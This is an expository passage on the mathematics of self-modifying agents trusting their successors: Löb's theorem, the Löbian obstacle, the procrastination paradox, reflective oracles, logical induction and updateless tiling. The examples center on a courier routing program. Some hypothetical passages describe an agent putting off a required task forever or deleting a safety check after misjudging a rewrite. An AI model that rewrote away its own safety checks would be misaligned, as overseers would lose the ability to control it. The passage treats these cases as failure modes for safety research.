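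if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

PA can therefore prove that A is true if PA proves A only when PA also proves A. The argument uses a sentence, L, that refers to itself by the same method that lets a program refer to its own source code.

1. Let L be the sentence "If PA proves L, then A."
2. Suppose PA proves L. Then PA proves □L → A, because that is what L states.
3. PA also proves □L, because a computer could check the proof of L, and PA can reproduce every step of that check.
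4. From these two results, PA proves A. So if PA proves L, it proves A, or □L → □A. PA can carry out all of this reasoning itself.
5. Now assume that PA proves □A → A. Together with step 4, this means that PA proves □L → A.
6. But □L → A is what L states, so PA proves L.
7. PA therefore proves □L, as in step 3, and with step 5 it proves A.

If A is the false statement 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a consistent PA cannot prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. In other words, a consistent PA cannot prove that it never proves a contradiction, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Both theorems also hold for stronger systems, as long as a computer can list their axioms, so adding axioms doesn't solve the problem.

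### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to what they called tiling agents, which build successors of the same design.

Suppose such an agent reasons in a formal system T and has a goal G, for example that no van drives onto a closed bridge. It takes an action b only if T proves b → G, meaning that the action leads to the goal. It then considers building a faster successor that uses the same system and rule. It would have to reason as follows.

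1. Building the successor is an action, so there has to be a proof in T that it leads to G.
2. The agent doesn't know what the successor will do, but it does know that the successor will take an action b only if T proves b → G.
3. To conclude that those actions really lead to G, the agent needs T to prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action b that the successor might take, where □ now refers to proofs in T.
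4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves to be safe.

The agent could therefore approve the successor only by first proving that each of the successor's possible actions was safe, and the Vingean principle rules that out. The designers can't simply add the missing assumption to T either. Let b be the action of driving a van onto the bridge while it is closed. If T proved "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe", then by Löb's theorem T would also prove that b is safe.

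A consistent agent that relies on proof can't prove in general that a successor using the same proof system will be right. This is called the Löbian obstacle, and MIRI describes it as preventing an agent from justifying even obviously safe rewrites.

The agent already acts on proofs in T, and it would accept a finished proof from its successor after checking it. However, it can't justify trusting proofs it hasn't seen. It could require the successor to submit every proof for approval, but then the old program would have to keep running as the new one's auditor, and the company would gain little from the new program's speed.

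The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine when the value of a rewrite depends on what the new proof searcher will later prove. The target theorem compares two programs, so the machine might avoid the problem in some cases, such as when it can show that the new program will do exactly what the old one would have done, but sooner and with fewer resources. It is less clear how the machine could approve a searcher that would find different rewrites.

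### Trust that runs out

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system than its own. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic (PA), and let T₁ be PA with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same kind of axioms about T₁, and T₃ adds them about T₂. Each system proves that the theorems of the systems below it are true in general, but none proves this about its own theorems.

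| | System in use | Systems that a successor may use |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | T₃ | T₂, T₁ or T₀ |
| After one rewrite | T₂ | T₁ or T₀ |
| After two rewrites | T₁ | T₀ |
| After three rewrites | T₀ | None as strong as T₀ |

After three rewrites, the program can't approve another successor that reasons as well as it does, though it may still fix parts of itself whose behaviour it can check directly. Unlike the endless upward regress of auditors, this one goes down and stops. The number of rewrites doesn't depend on how good they are or on whether the courier company still needs them.

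Starting at a higher level only delays the end. A program that starts with T₁₀₀₀ and rewrites itself every night runs out in less than three years. The designers could define a system that proves the soundness of every Tₙ. A program with this system can choose any n for its first successor, but it has to choose one, and the countdown starts from there. Even stronger systems exist, like the transfinite levels in Lipman's model, but they don't help, since any descending series of such levels ends after finitely many steps.

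### An endless chain and a task that nobody does

An agent could rewrite itself forever if there is another series of systems, C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on without end, in which each system proves that the next is sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed such a series and showed that its systems are consistent, but those systems are not sound.

Suppose the courier program's map still shows the closed bridge as open, and the program must eventually replace the map. Each night, the program builds its successor for the next night. If the version on night n can prove in the system Cₙ that some later version will replace the map, it leaves the map alone. Otherwise, it replaces the map at once.

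1. On night n, the program considers what its successor will do on night n + 1.
2. If the successor replaces the map, the task is done.
3. If the successor leaves the map alone, it must have proved in Cₙ₊₁ that a later version will replace it. Cₙ proves that Cₙ₊₁ is sound, so a later version will indeed replace it.
4. In both cases, somebody replaces the map after night n. The program has now proved this, so it leaves the map alone.
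5. The same reasoning applies on every night, so no version ever replaces the map.

This is the procrastination paradox, which *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes as incorrect reasoning that lets an agent put off an important task forever. Each version of the agent has a formally valid proof that the map will be replaced, but no version replaces it.

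In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that generalizes this. If every system in an infinite series extends PA and proves the soundness of the next, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A model is a collection of objects that satisfies all the axioms, and a nonstandard one contains extra "numbers" that come after all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a model, the program does replace the map, but on a night numbered with one of these extra "numbers", and that night will never arrive.

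As with the borrowed sugar, each version relies on the next one for the new map, and nobody ever supplies it.

### Trusting a successor never to do harm

An agent can keep an endless chain without the paradox if it gives up some of its trust, so that each system proves only that the next one is consistent, not that it is sound. Fallenstein describes such a chain, which came out of work with Paul Christiano, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*.

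The construction uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough for nearly all of mathematics. Number all possible proofs in ZFC. The system Dₙ then consists of PA and one more axiom:

if proof number n does not derive a contradiction from ZFC, then Dₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular n, PA can prove that proof number n doesn't derive a contradiction, so Dₙ proves that Dₙ₊₁ is consistent. But PA can't rule out a contradiction for all n at once, because that would prove the consistency of ZFC, which is beyond PA. This limitation keeps the chain from contradicting itself.

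To see why, suppose ZFC did contain a contradiction, and that the first proof of one had number 1,000. The extra axiom of D₁₀₀₀ would then have a false condition, so D₁₀₀₀ would be equivalent to PA. D₉₉₉ would be PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, D₉₉₈ would add the consistency of D₉₉₉, and so on up to D₀. This is a finite countdown of the earlier kind, and ZFC can prove that all its systems are consistent. Fallenstein uses this to show that if ZFC is consistent, every Dₙ is too.

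Consistency is enough for goals of the form "this never happens", as long as a finite calculation could reveal any violation. Suppose Dₙ₊₁ proved that no van will ever drive onto the closed bridge, but one did on night 40. Dₙ₊₁ could also prove that this happens by calculating events up to night 40, so it would be inconsistent. An agent that trusts its successor to be consistent can therefore trust the successor's proofs that an action will never cause such an accident. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world".

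The drawback is that the goal of replacing the map some day doesn't qualify. There is no night by which the program has definitely failed, so no finite calculation would expose a false proof. A deadline solves this problem, though not every worthwhile goal has a natural one. If the goal is to replace the map by night 30, a calculation up to night 30 shows whether the program succeeded, and the version running on night 30 can't leave the task to a successor.

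The systems in this chain also get weaker, because each proves something that the next cannot. However, Fallenstein shows that they stop declining after some point by a common measure of mathematical strength, so the agent can keep building successors indefinitely.

### One system with an unknown number

With another method, the successor can use exactly the same system as its builder. Researchers on tiling agents call it parametric polymorphism, after a term for code that works unchanged on many kinds of data. In a simplified version, the system T contains a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the axioms never specify. T extends PA with axioms of this form:

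if κ is greater than 0 and T proves a statement about κ, then that statement is true of κ − 1.

Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because each axiom goes from a proof about κ to a conclusion about κ − 1. The axioms are sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they assert nothing, so they hold. Everything T proves is therefore true when κ is 0, which is what the axioms assert when κ is 1. The same step shows that they hold when κ is 2, and so on.

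Suppose the courier program acts only if it can prove that the next κ nights will be free of accidents, and its successor, which takes over tomorrow, follows the same rule. From this, the axiom lets the program conclude that the first κ − 1 nights after the successor takes over will be safe, but not all κ. If the program can also prove that tonight is safe, it has the κ safe nights its rule requires. It can therefore approve the successor, and the successor can approve the next one in the same way.

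An outside observer can see that the argument holds for every value of κ, so there will never be an accident. The program itself proves only that there will be none for κ nights, and it isn't given the value of κ. The method also fails for tasks that take time, because the program can't prove that anyone will replace the map within κ nights if κ might be 0. It could make the proof conditional on κ being more than 5. But if its successor uses that condition, the program has to assume that κ − 1 is more than 5, so its own condition must be that κ is more than 6. The two programs then follow different rules, and the countdown returns because a chain of such programs needs a larger starting number for each additional rewrite.

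All these methods still require proof and give up something else. Other methods drop that requirement and let the agent assign probabilities to its own future conclusions.

### When Löb's theorem creates trust

Löb's theorem can also work in an agent's favour. Imagine an endless series of agents, numbered from 0, that take turns to choose among three options. Quit ends the series and pays nothing. Explode ends it with a loss of 10. Continue pays agent n an amount of 1/2ⁿ and passes the choice to the next agent. Each agent also counts what happens after its turn as part of its own payoff. If they all continue, agent 0 gets

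1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2.

But if agent 0 continues and agent 1 explodes, agent 0 gets 1 − 10 = −9, and would have done better to quit.

Each agent has a list of claims of the form "this option yields at least this much", ordered from the highest amount to the lowest. It searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) of each claim in turn and takes the option in the first claim it proves. The model leaves out the time these searches take.

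Suppose the first claim on agent 1's list is that exploding yields at least 0. This is false, so if PA is consistent, agent 1 will find no proof and will move on to its next claim. But agent 0 can't prove that this will happen. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every claim, including this one, and agent 1 would explode. To rule that out, agent 0 would have to prove that PA is consistent, which it can't do in PA. It therefore can't prove that continuing yields more than −9. When it reaches the claim that quitting yields at least 0, it proves that claim and quits, even though agent 1 would not have exploded.

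The result changes if every list starts with a suitable claim about continuing. Agent 0's first claim is that continuing yields at least 1.9, agent 1's is that it yields at least 0.95, and the amount keeps halving for later agents, so that it is always a little less than the agent would get if everyone continued. If PA can prove that all the lists start this way, each agent trusts the next.

1. Suppose PA proves that all the agents continue.
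2. Then PA also proves the first claim on every agent's list.
3. Every agent finds that proof, so they all continue.
4. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves that all the agents continue, then they all continue".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they all continue. Each agent can therefore prove its first claim, and does continue.

The agents don't need a descending series of systems or a proof that PA is consistent. But their trust is fragile because it depends on the order in which their successors look for proofs. If even one pointless claim about exploding comes too early in agent 1's list, agent 0 will quit. A pointless claim about quitting does less damage, because agent 0 would still get its reward of 1 if its successor wrongly quit. An engineer probably wouldn't see the list's order as a safety feature and might change it to save time.

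### Auditing a program that somebody else wrote

So far, the agent has known its successor's rule, but an auditor may receive a program with no explanation of how it works. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s that no method can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes and only some programs have it.

For example, the courier company might want an auditor that can tell, for every proposed route chooser, whether it will ever set the rush-hour weight above 2. For any program P, someone could write a route chooser that runs P and then sets the weight to 3 if P halts. This route chooser breaks the limit if and only if P halts, so an auditor that was always right would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

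Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reach a similar conclusion about self-improvement in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They use Kleene's theorem to construct programs that simulate and rewrite their own code, and prove that no general method can decide whether a rewrite is an improvement. They also argue that the rewrites these programs make are equivalent to the Gödel machine's, so the global optimality theorem would apply to these programs too. According to the paper, the self-improving systems built so far rely on statistical estimates and tests instead of proofs.

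Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime. An auditor could therefore, in principle, test every possible day. But if each of 50 deliveries can go to any of 100 addresses, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible lists of deliveries for one day, even before counting differences in traffic. So although Schmidhuber's reply removes the impossibility, most of the work remains, because the auditor still needs a proof that covers many cases at once.

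His other reply seems better to me. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving things about particular programs, especially simple ones. If a route chooser's last step replaces any weight above 2 with 2, a short proof shows that it respects the limit. The auditor can therefore approve programs for which it has a proof and reject the rest. It will reject some safe programs, but it will never have to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe.

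### Making the proposer supply the proof

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes building self-modifying systems on this principle. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have written programming languages with a tower of levels, in which each level runs the one below and a program can change the levels above it. They found these languages very hard to reason about. Mitchell Wand, whom Amin cites, showed that in one such setting two pieces of code are safely interchangeable only if they are identical except for variable names.

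Amin's design has three parts. The substrate is the system that changes, such as the route chooser. The proposer suggests a change and supplies evidence for it. The gate checks the evidence and admits or refuses the change. The proposer can be a person, a search program or a large language model, and nobody has to trust it, because a bad proposal with a bad proof will fail the check. Amin thinks the design has become practical because proof-checking software has improved and language models can now write proofs along with code.

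In her main example, the gate requires a proof that each change is a conservative extension, meaning that whatever worked before still gives the same result. The basic language gives no meaning to an expression that uses a number as an operation, such as (2 3 4). One proposed change makes such an expression multiply its numbers, so (2 3 4) gives 24. Expressions that already worked keep their results, such as (+ 1 2), which still gives 3, so the change has a valid proof and the gate admits it. Another proposed change would double every numerical result, turning that 3 into a 6, so it has no valid proof and the gate rejects it.

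That policy would not have helped after the bridge closed. Any correction to the midday predictions changes existing results, so a gate that admitted only conservative extensions would have blocked it. Amin allows other policies, such as requiring a proof that the new code meets a specification. The company could have required that no correction make the predictions worse on the recorded morning trips, which would have stopped the weight from rising to 1.73. But somebody has to think of that requirement, and a proof shows only that the code satisfies it.

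The gates can change too. Amin's tower stores the policy for each gate one level up, and the system can modify that policy only if the gate at the higher level approves. An agent can therefore audit the rules of its own auditor. The same small proof checker, from a system called Lean, examines the evidence at every level, so it is the only part that everybody has to trust.

The design avoids the Löbian obstacle as long as this checker stays the same, because the gate requires a proof that the new code preserves certain results, not a proof that everything the checker accepts is true. The obstacle could return if the system replaced the checker with a faster one. The system might be able to prove that the new checker accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, which would give people who trusted the old checker good reason to trust the new one. But by Löb's theorem, the system still couldn't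 prove that everything either checker accepts is true.

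## Self-trust by probability instead of proof

An agent that can't prove its successor's conclusions are right might still consider them very likely to be right. People usually trust each other this way, and an agent that does the same may avoid the Löbian obstacle. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. He did not show that agents who reason this way would keep their own design.

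Giving up certainty helps because it allows answers between yes and no. If the forecaster must name one road, it can't correctly forecast Contrary, the agent that defies its forecaster. But suppose the forecaster can give the main road any probability x, and Contrary takes that road with probability 1 − x. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are still wrong, because they lead to probabilities of 1 and 0. A forecast of 0.5 is correct because it leads to a probability of 0.5, which makes it a fixed point.

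### A probability function that describes itself

Logicians have long faced the same difficulty with the sentence "This sentence is not true", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Because of such sentences, no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for all its own sentences. Some logicians define truth for each language in a richer language one level up, which creates a hierarchy like the stack of auditors. Others treat some sentences as neither true nor false, but then many ordinary statements made in a language about itself also lose their truth values.

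Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász took a third approach. A language can't contain its own definition of truth, but according to the excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), it can contain its own "subjective probability" function.

Let P be a function that gives every sentence a probability, including sentences about P. Ideally, P would give probability 1 to "P(φ) is between a and b" if and only if P(φ) really is between a and b. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why no function can do this. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) is less than 1, then G is true, so P must give G probability 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, then P gives probability 1 to "P(G) is less than 1", so P(G) must be less than 1, which is also a contradiction.

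The reflection principle therefore keeps only the "if" half. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

To see how this avoids the contradiction, let H be the sentence "P(H) is less than 0.8".

1. Suppose P(H) is 0.7. This is between 0.6 and 0.8, so P gives probability 1 to "P(H) is between 0.6 and 0.8". That statement implies H, so P(H) would have to be 1.
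2. Suppose P(H) is 0.9. Then P gives probability 1 to "P(H) is between 0.8 and 1", which implies that H is false, so P(H) would have to be 0.
3. The same reasoning excludes every other value except 0.8.

The principle holds only for open intervals, which leave out their endpoints. Since P(H) is 0.8, P gives probability 1 to "P(H) is between 0.79 and 0.81" and to "P(H) is between 0.7999 and 0.8001". No such statement settles whether P(H) is slightly below 0.8, so H can keep its probability of 0.8. If the principle also covered closed intervals, which include their endpoints, it would apply to the interval from 0.8 to 0.8, and P would give probability 1 to "P(H) is exactly 0.8". That would make H false, so P(H) would have to be 0, not 0.8. An agent that uses P can therefore know its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not exactly.

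The proof that such a function exists uses a fixed point. Any probability function Q has a list of true statements about the intervals its values lie in, and some probability functions give probability 1 to every statement on Q's list. A theorem from topology guarantees that at least one function gives probability 1 to every statement on its own list. That function describes its own values, so it doesn't need a separate, higher-level language to describe them.

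*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents this as a new approach to the problem of trusting successors, but it leaves much of the problem unsolved. The proof doesn't give a practical way to compute P. P also can't endorse its own design, because giving probability 1 to the general statement that it obeys the reflection principle would lead to a contradiction. A function can also describe its own probabilities accurately even if they are badly wrong. If P gives probability 0.99 to the claim that the courier program's midday predictions are right, the principle guarantees only that P is right that this probability is close to 0.99.

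### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies a similar idea to programs that predict each other. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can always answer. The oracle in this paper takes a number p and a program M that must finish and output 0 or 1. It reports whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, and M may consult the same oracle while it runs.

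The oracle always answers yes if the probability is greater than p and always answers no if it is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with a probability greater than 0.5. The program outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so it always does the opposite of what the oracle predicts.

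| Chance that the oracle answers yes | Chance that the program outputs 1 | What the oracle's rule requires | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Always yes | No |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Always yes | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Any mixture of answers | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Always no | No |

If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. That puts the program exactly at the threshold, where the rule allows a random answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can satisfy the rule for all such programs. But the oracle doesn't predict what the program will do on a particular run. Each call is a separate random draw, so two calls may give different answers.

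The courier program's auditors have a clear order because each inspects the one below, but two agents that predict each other have no such order. In the game of Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If both players are ordinary programs that try to simulate each other, neither simulation ever finishes. With a reflective oracle, each can query it to learn which of its own actions has the higher expected payoff, treating the other player as an ordinary part of the world. Each then shows heads half the time. This solution relies on a fixed point instead of a ladder of levels. In general, such agents play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

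The two players must share an oracle, however. Suppose two vans meet on a narrow road and can pass if both keep left or both keep right. There is a reflective oracle for each of these equilibria. If one van uses the oracle for keeping left and the other uses the oracle for keeping right, they collide. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) concedes that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify. It also notes that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's behaviour, though the program may never be able to confirm that they have settled.

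### A market in mathematical claims

An agent that audits its own code also needs probabilities for the results of calculations it hasn't finished. The ordinary laws of probability don't allow uncertainty about those results, as Savage showed with the example of a person betting on a digit of π they haven't calculated.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offers a partial solution. It describes an imaginary market that sells shares in every mathematical claim. A share pays 1 dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the claim's probability. The market sets new prices every day, while a slow process proves theorems one after another. The traders are all the strategies that an efficient program could follow, meaning one whose running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

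A trader exploits a market if the trader's possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible profits grow without limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) calls such a market a logical inductor and states the main theorem, which is that for any process that proves theorems, some computable series of prices meets the criterion.

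Suppose the market kept charging 20 cents for the claim that the nth digit of π is a 7, for larger and larger n. As far as anyone knows, a tenth of the digits are 7s and no efficient program can tell which. A trader could sell one share in each claim and pay out a dollar a tenth of the time, making an average profit of 10 cents a share. The total profit would grow without limit, so the price must approach 10 cents, and it does so long before anyone has calculated the digits.

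To set its prices, the algorithm gives each simulated trader a budget and combines them all into one large trader. It then looks for prices at which this large trader can gain almost nothing. On day n, the large trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever claims are true, so over all the days it can gain no more than

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the large one could too, so none can. Another fixed point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. The algorithm requires every trader to change its orders gradually as prices change, so no trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling at a particular price. For the claim "today's price of this claim is below 80 cents", traders buy if the price is too low and sell if it is too high. Over time, the price of such claims approaches 80 cents.

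A logical inductor also becomes confident in the axioms it works with. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but an inductor based on it assigns a probability on each day n that no proof of up to f(n) symbols contains a contradiction. That probability approaches 1 as n increases, for any computable function f, however fast f grows. The inductor never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent in general, because the axioms leave that question open.

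### What the self-trust theorem covers

A logical inductor learns to trust its own later prices too. Garrabrant and colleagues summarise their self-trust theorem roughly as

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

The left-hand side is the probability the inductor gives the claim φ today, supposing its later probability for φ will exceed p. The sign ≳ means "at least", apart from an error that shrinks towards zero over time.

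For example, φ might be the claim that a new route chooser never sets the rush-hour weight above 2. Today's price for φ is 30 cents, but conditional on the price in 100 days being above 95 cents, today's probability for φ is at least about 0.95. The inductor doesn't need to know what it will learn by then, or to prove that its later reasoning will be sound. An agent that relied only on proofs could not trust its successors in this way.

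Today's price also matches the average of the later prices the inductor expects. If it expects a one in four chance that φ will later cost 90 cents, and otherwise expects it to cost 10 cents, today's price should be

¼ × 90 + ¾ × 10 = 30 cents.

The theorem makes an exception for paradoxes. Let φ be the claim "the later price of φ is below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so trusting that price would be a mistake. The exact theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "greater than p" with one that takes effect gradually just above p. An inductor can trust its later prices in general and still recognise that a later price for such a claim would be wrong.

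These results concern long series of claims, so a price can still be badly wrong on any given day, and Garrabrant and colleagues give only weak bounds on how long the learning takes. The theorem also compares one algorithm's prices on two dates, so it doesn't apply to a successor with a different design, even one that sets better prices.

More importantly, the theorem covers beliefs but not actions. Garrabrant and colleagues state that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, even about which claims to think about. An agent could trust all its later beliefs and still prefer to rewrite itself if it expected to act badly on them.

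### Trying to extend trust to actions

*Seeking Collaborators* describes self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modifications. Researchers say a property of an agent tiles if the agent has no wish to change it over time, as a pattern of tiles repeats across a floor. *Tiling Agents*, an index of posts on the subject on the forum LessWrong, lists two attempts at tiling from 2018 by a contributor called Diffractor, who labelled the second preliminary.

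The first attempt contains a theorem about an agent that uses a logical inductor to estimate the value of its actions. Under certain assumptions, the agent eventually expects to gain nothing by handing over its next ten decisions to another efficient program. Ten can be replaced by any fixed number, but not by one that keeps growing as the agent learns.

The agent must also be able to work out the other program's choices in advance, so that program can't respond to new observations. For the courier company, this excludes any successor that looks at the traffic. The requirement also avoids the hardest part of the problem, trusting a program whose choices the agent can't foresee.

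Trust over longer periods is difficult because small doubts add up. If an agent were 99% sure each night that its successor would keep to a plan, and the doubts were independent, it would be only 37% sure that the plan would survive 100 nights. Learning reduces the doubt about each night, but a longer plan has more nights. An agent also gets little evidence about rewrites it never carries out, so it may never correct mistaken estimates of their effects.

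### An agent with no reason to rewrite itself

Demski and colleagues instead use updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that would pay gains 45 dollars on average, while one that would refuse gains nothing.

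An ordinary agent refuses to pay once it sees heads, because by then it can only lose money. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent pays without needing to rewrite itself.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, with a response for every possible situation, in a single calculation. If only outward behaviour matters, the agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification, because a policy without it can produce the same behaviour. But this agent has already made all its decisions, so it never has to trust a later one.

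A more realistic version chooses one action at a time, which can cause coordination problems. Suppose the agent has to press a button twice. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 dollars for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is 80% likely to press red the other time, pressing red is worth 4 dollars on average and pressing green only 2. It may therefore press red both times, although it would get more by pressing green both times.

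The main theorem assumes the agent doesn't face such problems. Suppose the courier program chooses its actions this way. It can rewrite itself tonight to use the ring road whenever a bridge closes, or leave that decision for later. The argument against the rewrite is as follows.

1. The rewrite is worth the same as an outwardly identical action tonight that changes no code, supposing that the program would use the ring road after a closure anyway. This is a fairness assumption. It excludes rewards and punishments for how the program thinks.
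2. That combination is worth no more than the best combination of an action tonight and a specific response to a closure.
3. The best combination is worth no more than acting well tonight and later choosing "whichever response belongs to the best combination". The program must believe this without knowing which response that is.
4. The program is sure that this response is also the one it would choose by considering the closure separately. This excludes problems like the one with the buttons.
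5. The program is sure that it will follow its usual decision rule after a closure, so it already expects to make that choice. The rewrite is therefore worth no more than the best action that leaves the code alone.

The theorem also assumes that each rewrite changes the response to only one other situation and can't trigger further rewrites. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this is a severe restriction. It rules out replacing the whole route chooser, which is the kind of change that makes it hard to trust a successor.

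They also find the third step too demanding, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. An agent that can do this has solved much of the problem of trusting decisions it can't foresee. The assumptions about coordination and future choices also concern what the agent believes, so a program that overrates its own judgment could meet them all without fixing its faults.

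The conclusion is limited too, because it rules out only a strict preference for self-modification. If the program valued deleting a safety check exactly as much as keeping it, it might do either. The theorem also holds whatever the program's goal is, so it doesn't protect against a bad one.

Logical induction fits badly with updateless decisions, so it does not readily supply the missing account of reasoning under uncertainty. An updateless agent relies on its earliest probabilities, but a logical inductor's first prices, which serve as its probabilities, can be almost anything because it has done so little computation by then. Demski and colleagues want an agent that uses its later conclusions whenever doing so is an advantage. They suggest conditions that might achieve this but have not proved a theorem.

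An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, claims to remove the need for perfect estimates. It first shows that if the agent's estimate in the third step is wrong by ε, a rewrite can seem better by at most ε. It then considers an agent that faces the same choices repeatedly and learns from the results. Under further assumptions, the average amount by which a rewrite seems better tends to zero.

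An average error that tends to zero is weak protection against a permanent change. Suppose the agent greatly overvalued a rewrite on nights 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. By night 10,000 it would have done so on 100 nights, or 1% of them, and the percentage would keep falling. But the mistakes would never stop, and a single one could lead the agent to delete a safety check.

The follow-up also requires either strong assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations are related or a commitment to try every relevant combination of actions infinitely often. A courier company could not reasonably make that commitment if one of the actions were driving onto a closed bridge. The result still covers only rewrites that change one response and leave the agent with the same logical inductor. If the successor had its own inductor, it would have its own prices, and part of the proof would need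 a way for one agent to evaluate the other's prices.

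## What judges a change to the standard of judgment

The nightly auditor's criterion, a mean error of at most 5 minutes, worked badly after the bridge closed because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. A full audit of the program would have to examine the criterion too. But judging whether another criterion would be better requires a criterion, and the same question applies to that one.

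Suppose the company considers judging the predictions by their average miss, which counts errors in both directions. Under that standard, an auditor that could adjust only the rush-hour weight would keep it at 1.00.

| Criterion in use | Final weight | Mean error (minutes) | Average miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 1.73 | 2.7 | 17.3 |
| Average miss | 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Each criterion gives the better result by its own measure, so an auditor using either one would have no reason to adopt the other.

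### Where the reasons can stop

The three classical responses to a regress all apply here. The company could decide, without examining why, that the average miss is what matters. It could argue in a circle, trusting the average miss because it matches customers' complaints and the complaints because they match the average miss. Or it could give a reason for its criterion, then a reason for that reason, and so on without end.

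None of these is satisfying, and Abram Demski explains why nothing better is available in a comment on Worley's *The Problem of the Criterion* (2021). People want every belief to have a reason, but they reject circles and endless chains of reasons, and no structure can meet all three demands. If someone has only ten beliefs and each rests on another, tracing the reasons back must lead to a repeated belief within ten steps.

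Demski concludes that the demands are naive. Failing to meet them usually does little harm, since a person who can't justify her way of reasoning will go on reasoning anyway. The danger is greater for an agent that can modify itself, because it might delete any part of its reasoning that it can't justify.

### Examining reasoning with the same reasoning

Yudkowsky discusses this problem in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He asks why we should expect the future to resemble the past. The obvious answer, that it always has, assumes that the past is a guide to the future.

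Evidence alone can't determine how an agent should learn from it. Suppose someone draws nine balls from an urn and gets three red and six white. If she thinks the maker of the urn chose the proportion of red balls at random, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If she thinks the urn started with ten balls of each colour, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the chance is 7/11. Drawing more white balls makes red less likely on the first assumption and more likely on the second.

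Yudkowsky treats "Should I trust my way of reasoning?" as an ordinary question. We can check how well our reasoning has worked, on which problems it fails, and whether the way our brains evolved makes it likely to be reliable. We have to use our present reasoning to do this, because we have no other. He distinguishes this from declaring an assumption off limits, because we keep examining our principles. If one does badly by our own standards, we change it and re-examine everything with the improved version.

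Using a standard to judge itself doesn't justify every circular argument. Yudkowsky imagines a sheet of paper with the claims written on it that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. The first claim supports both, but we reject them because we can't explain how the writing could have come to match the weight of real atoms. We can explain how our habit of learning from experience came to fit the world, since natural selection would have eliminated creatures that learned in the opposite way.

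Demski agrees with the approach but objects that the essay doesn't give readers a working way to tell good circles from bad ones. Yudkowsky leaves this to common sense, and in *My Kind of Reflection* he admits that he hasn't formalised the difference. He also denies that agreement with oneself is evidence of being right, since an imaginary map of a city and four copies of it will agree just as well as five accurate maps.

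One possible test is whether a circular justification could have counted against itself. The sheet of paper would read the same whatever helium weighed, whereas a method of prediction can have a bad record. This test rules out the sheet, but not the beings in another of Yudkowsky's examples, who believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When someone asks why they keep using a method that always fails, they answer that it has never worked before. Their verdict depends on the record, but they read it backwards, and we can say so only by relying on our own way of reading it.

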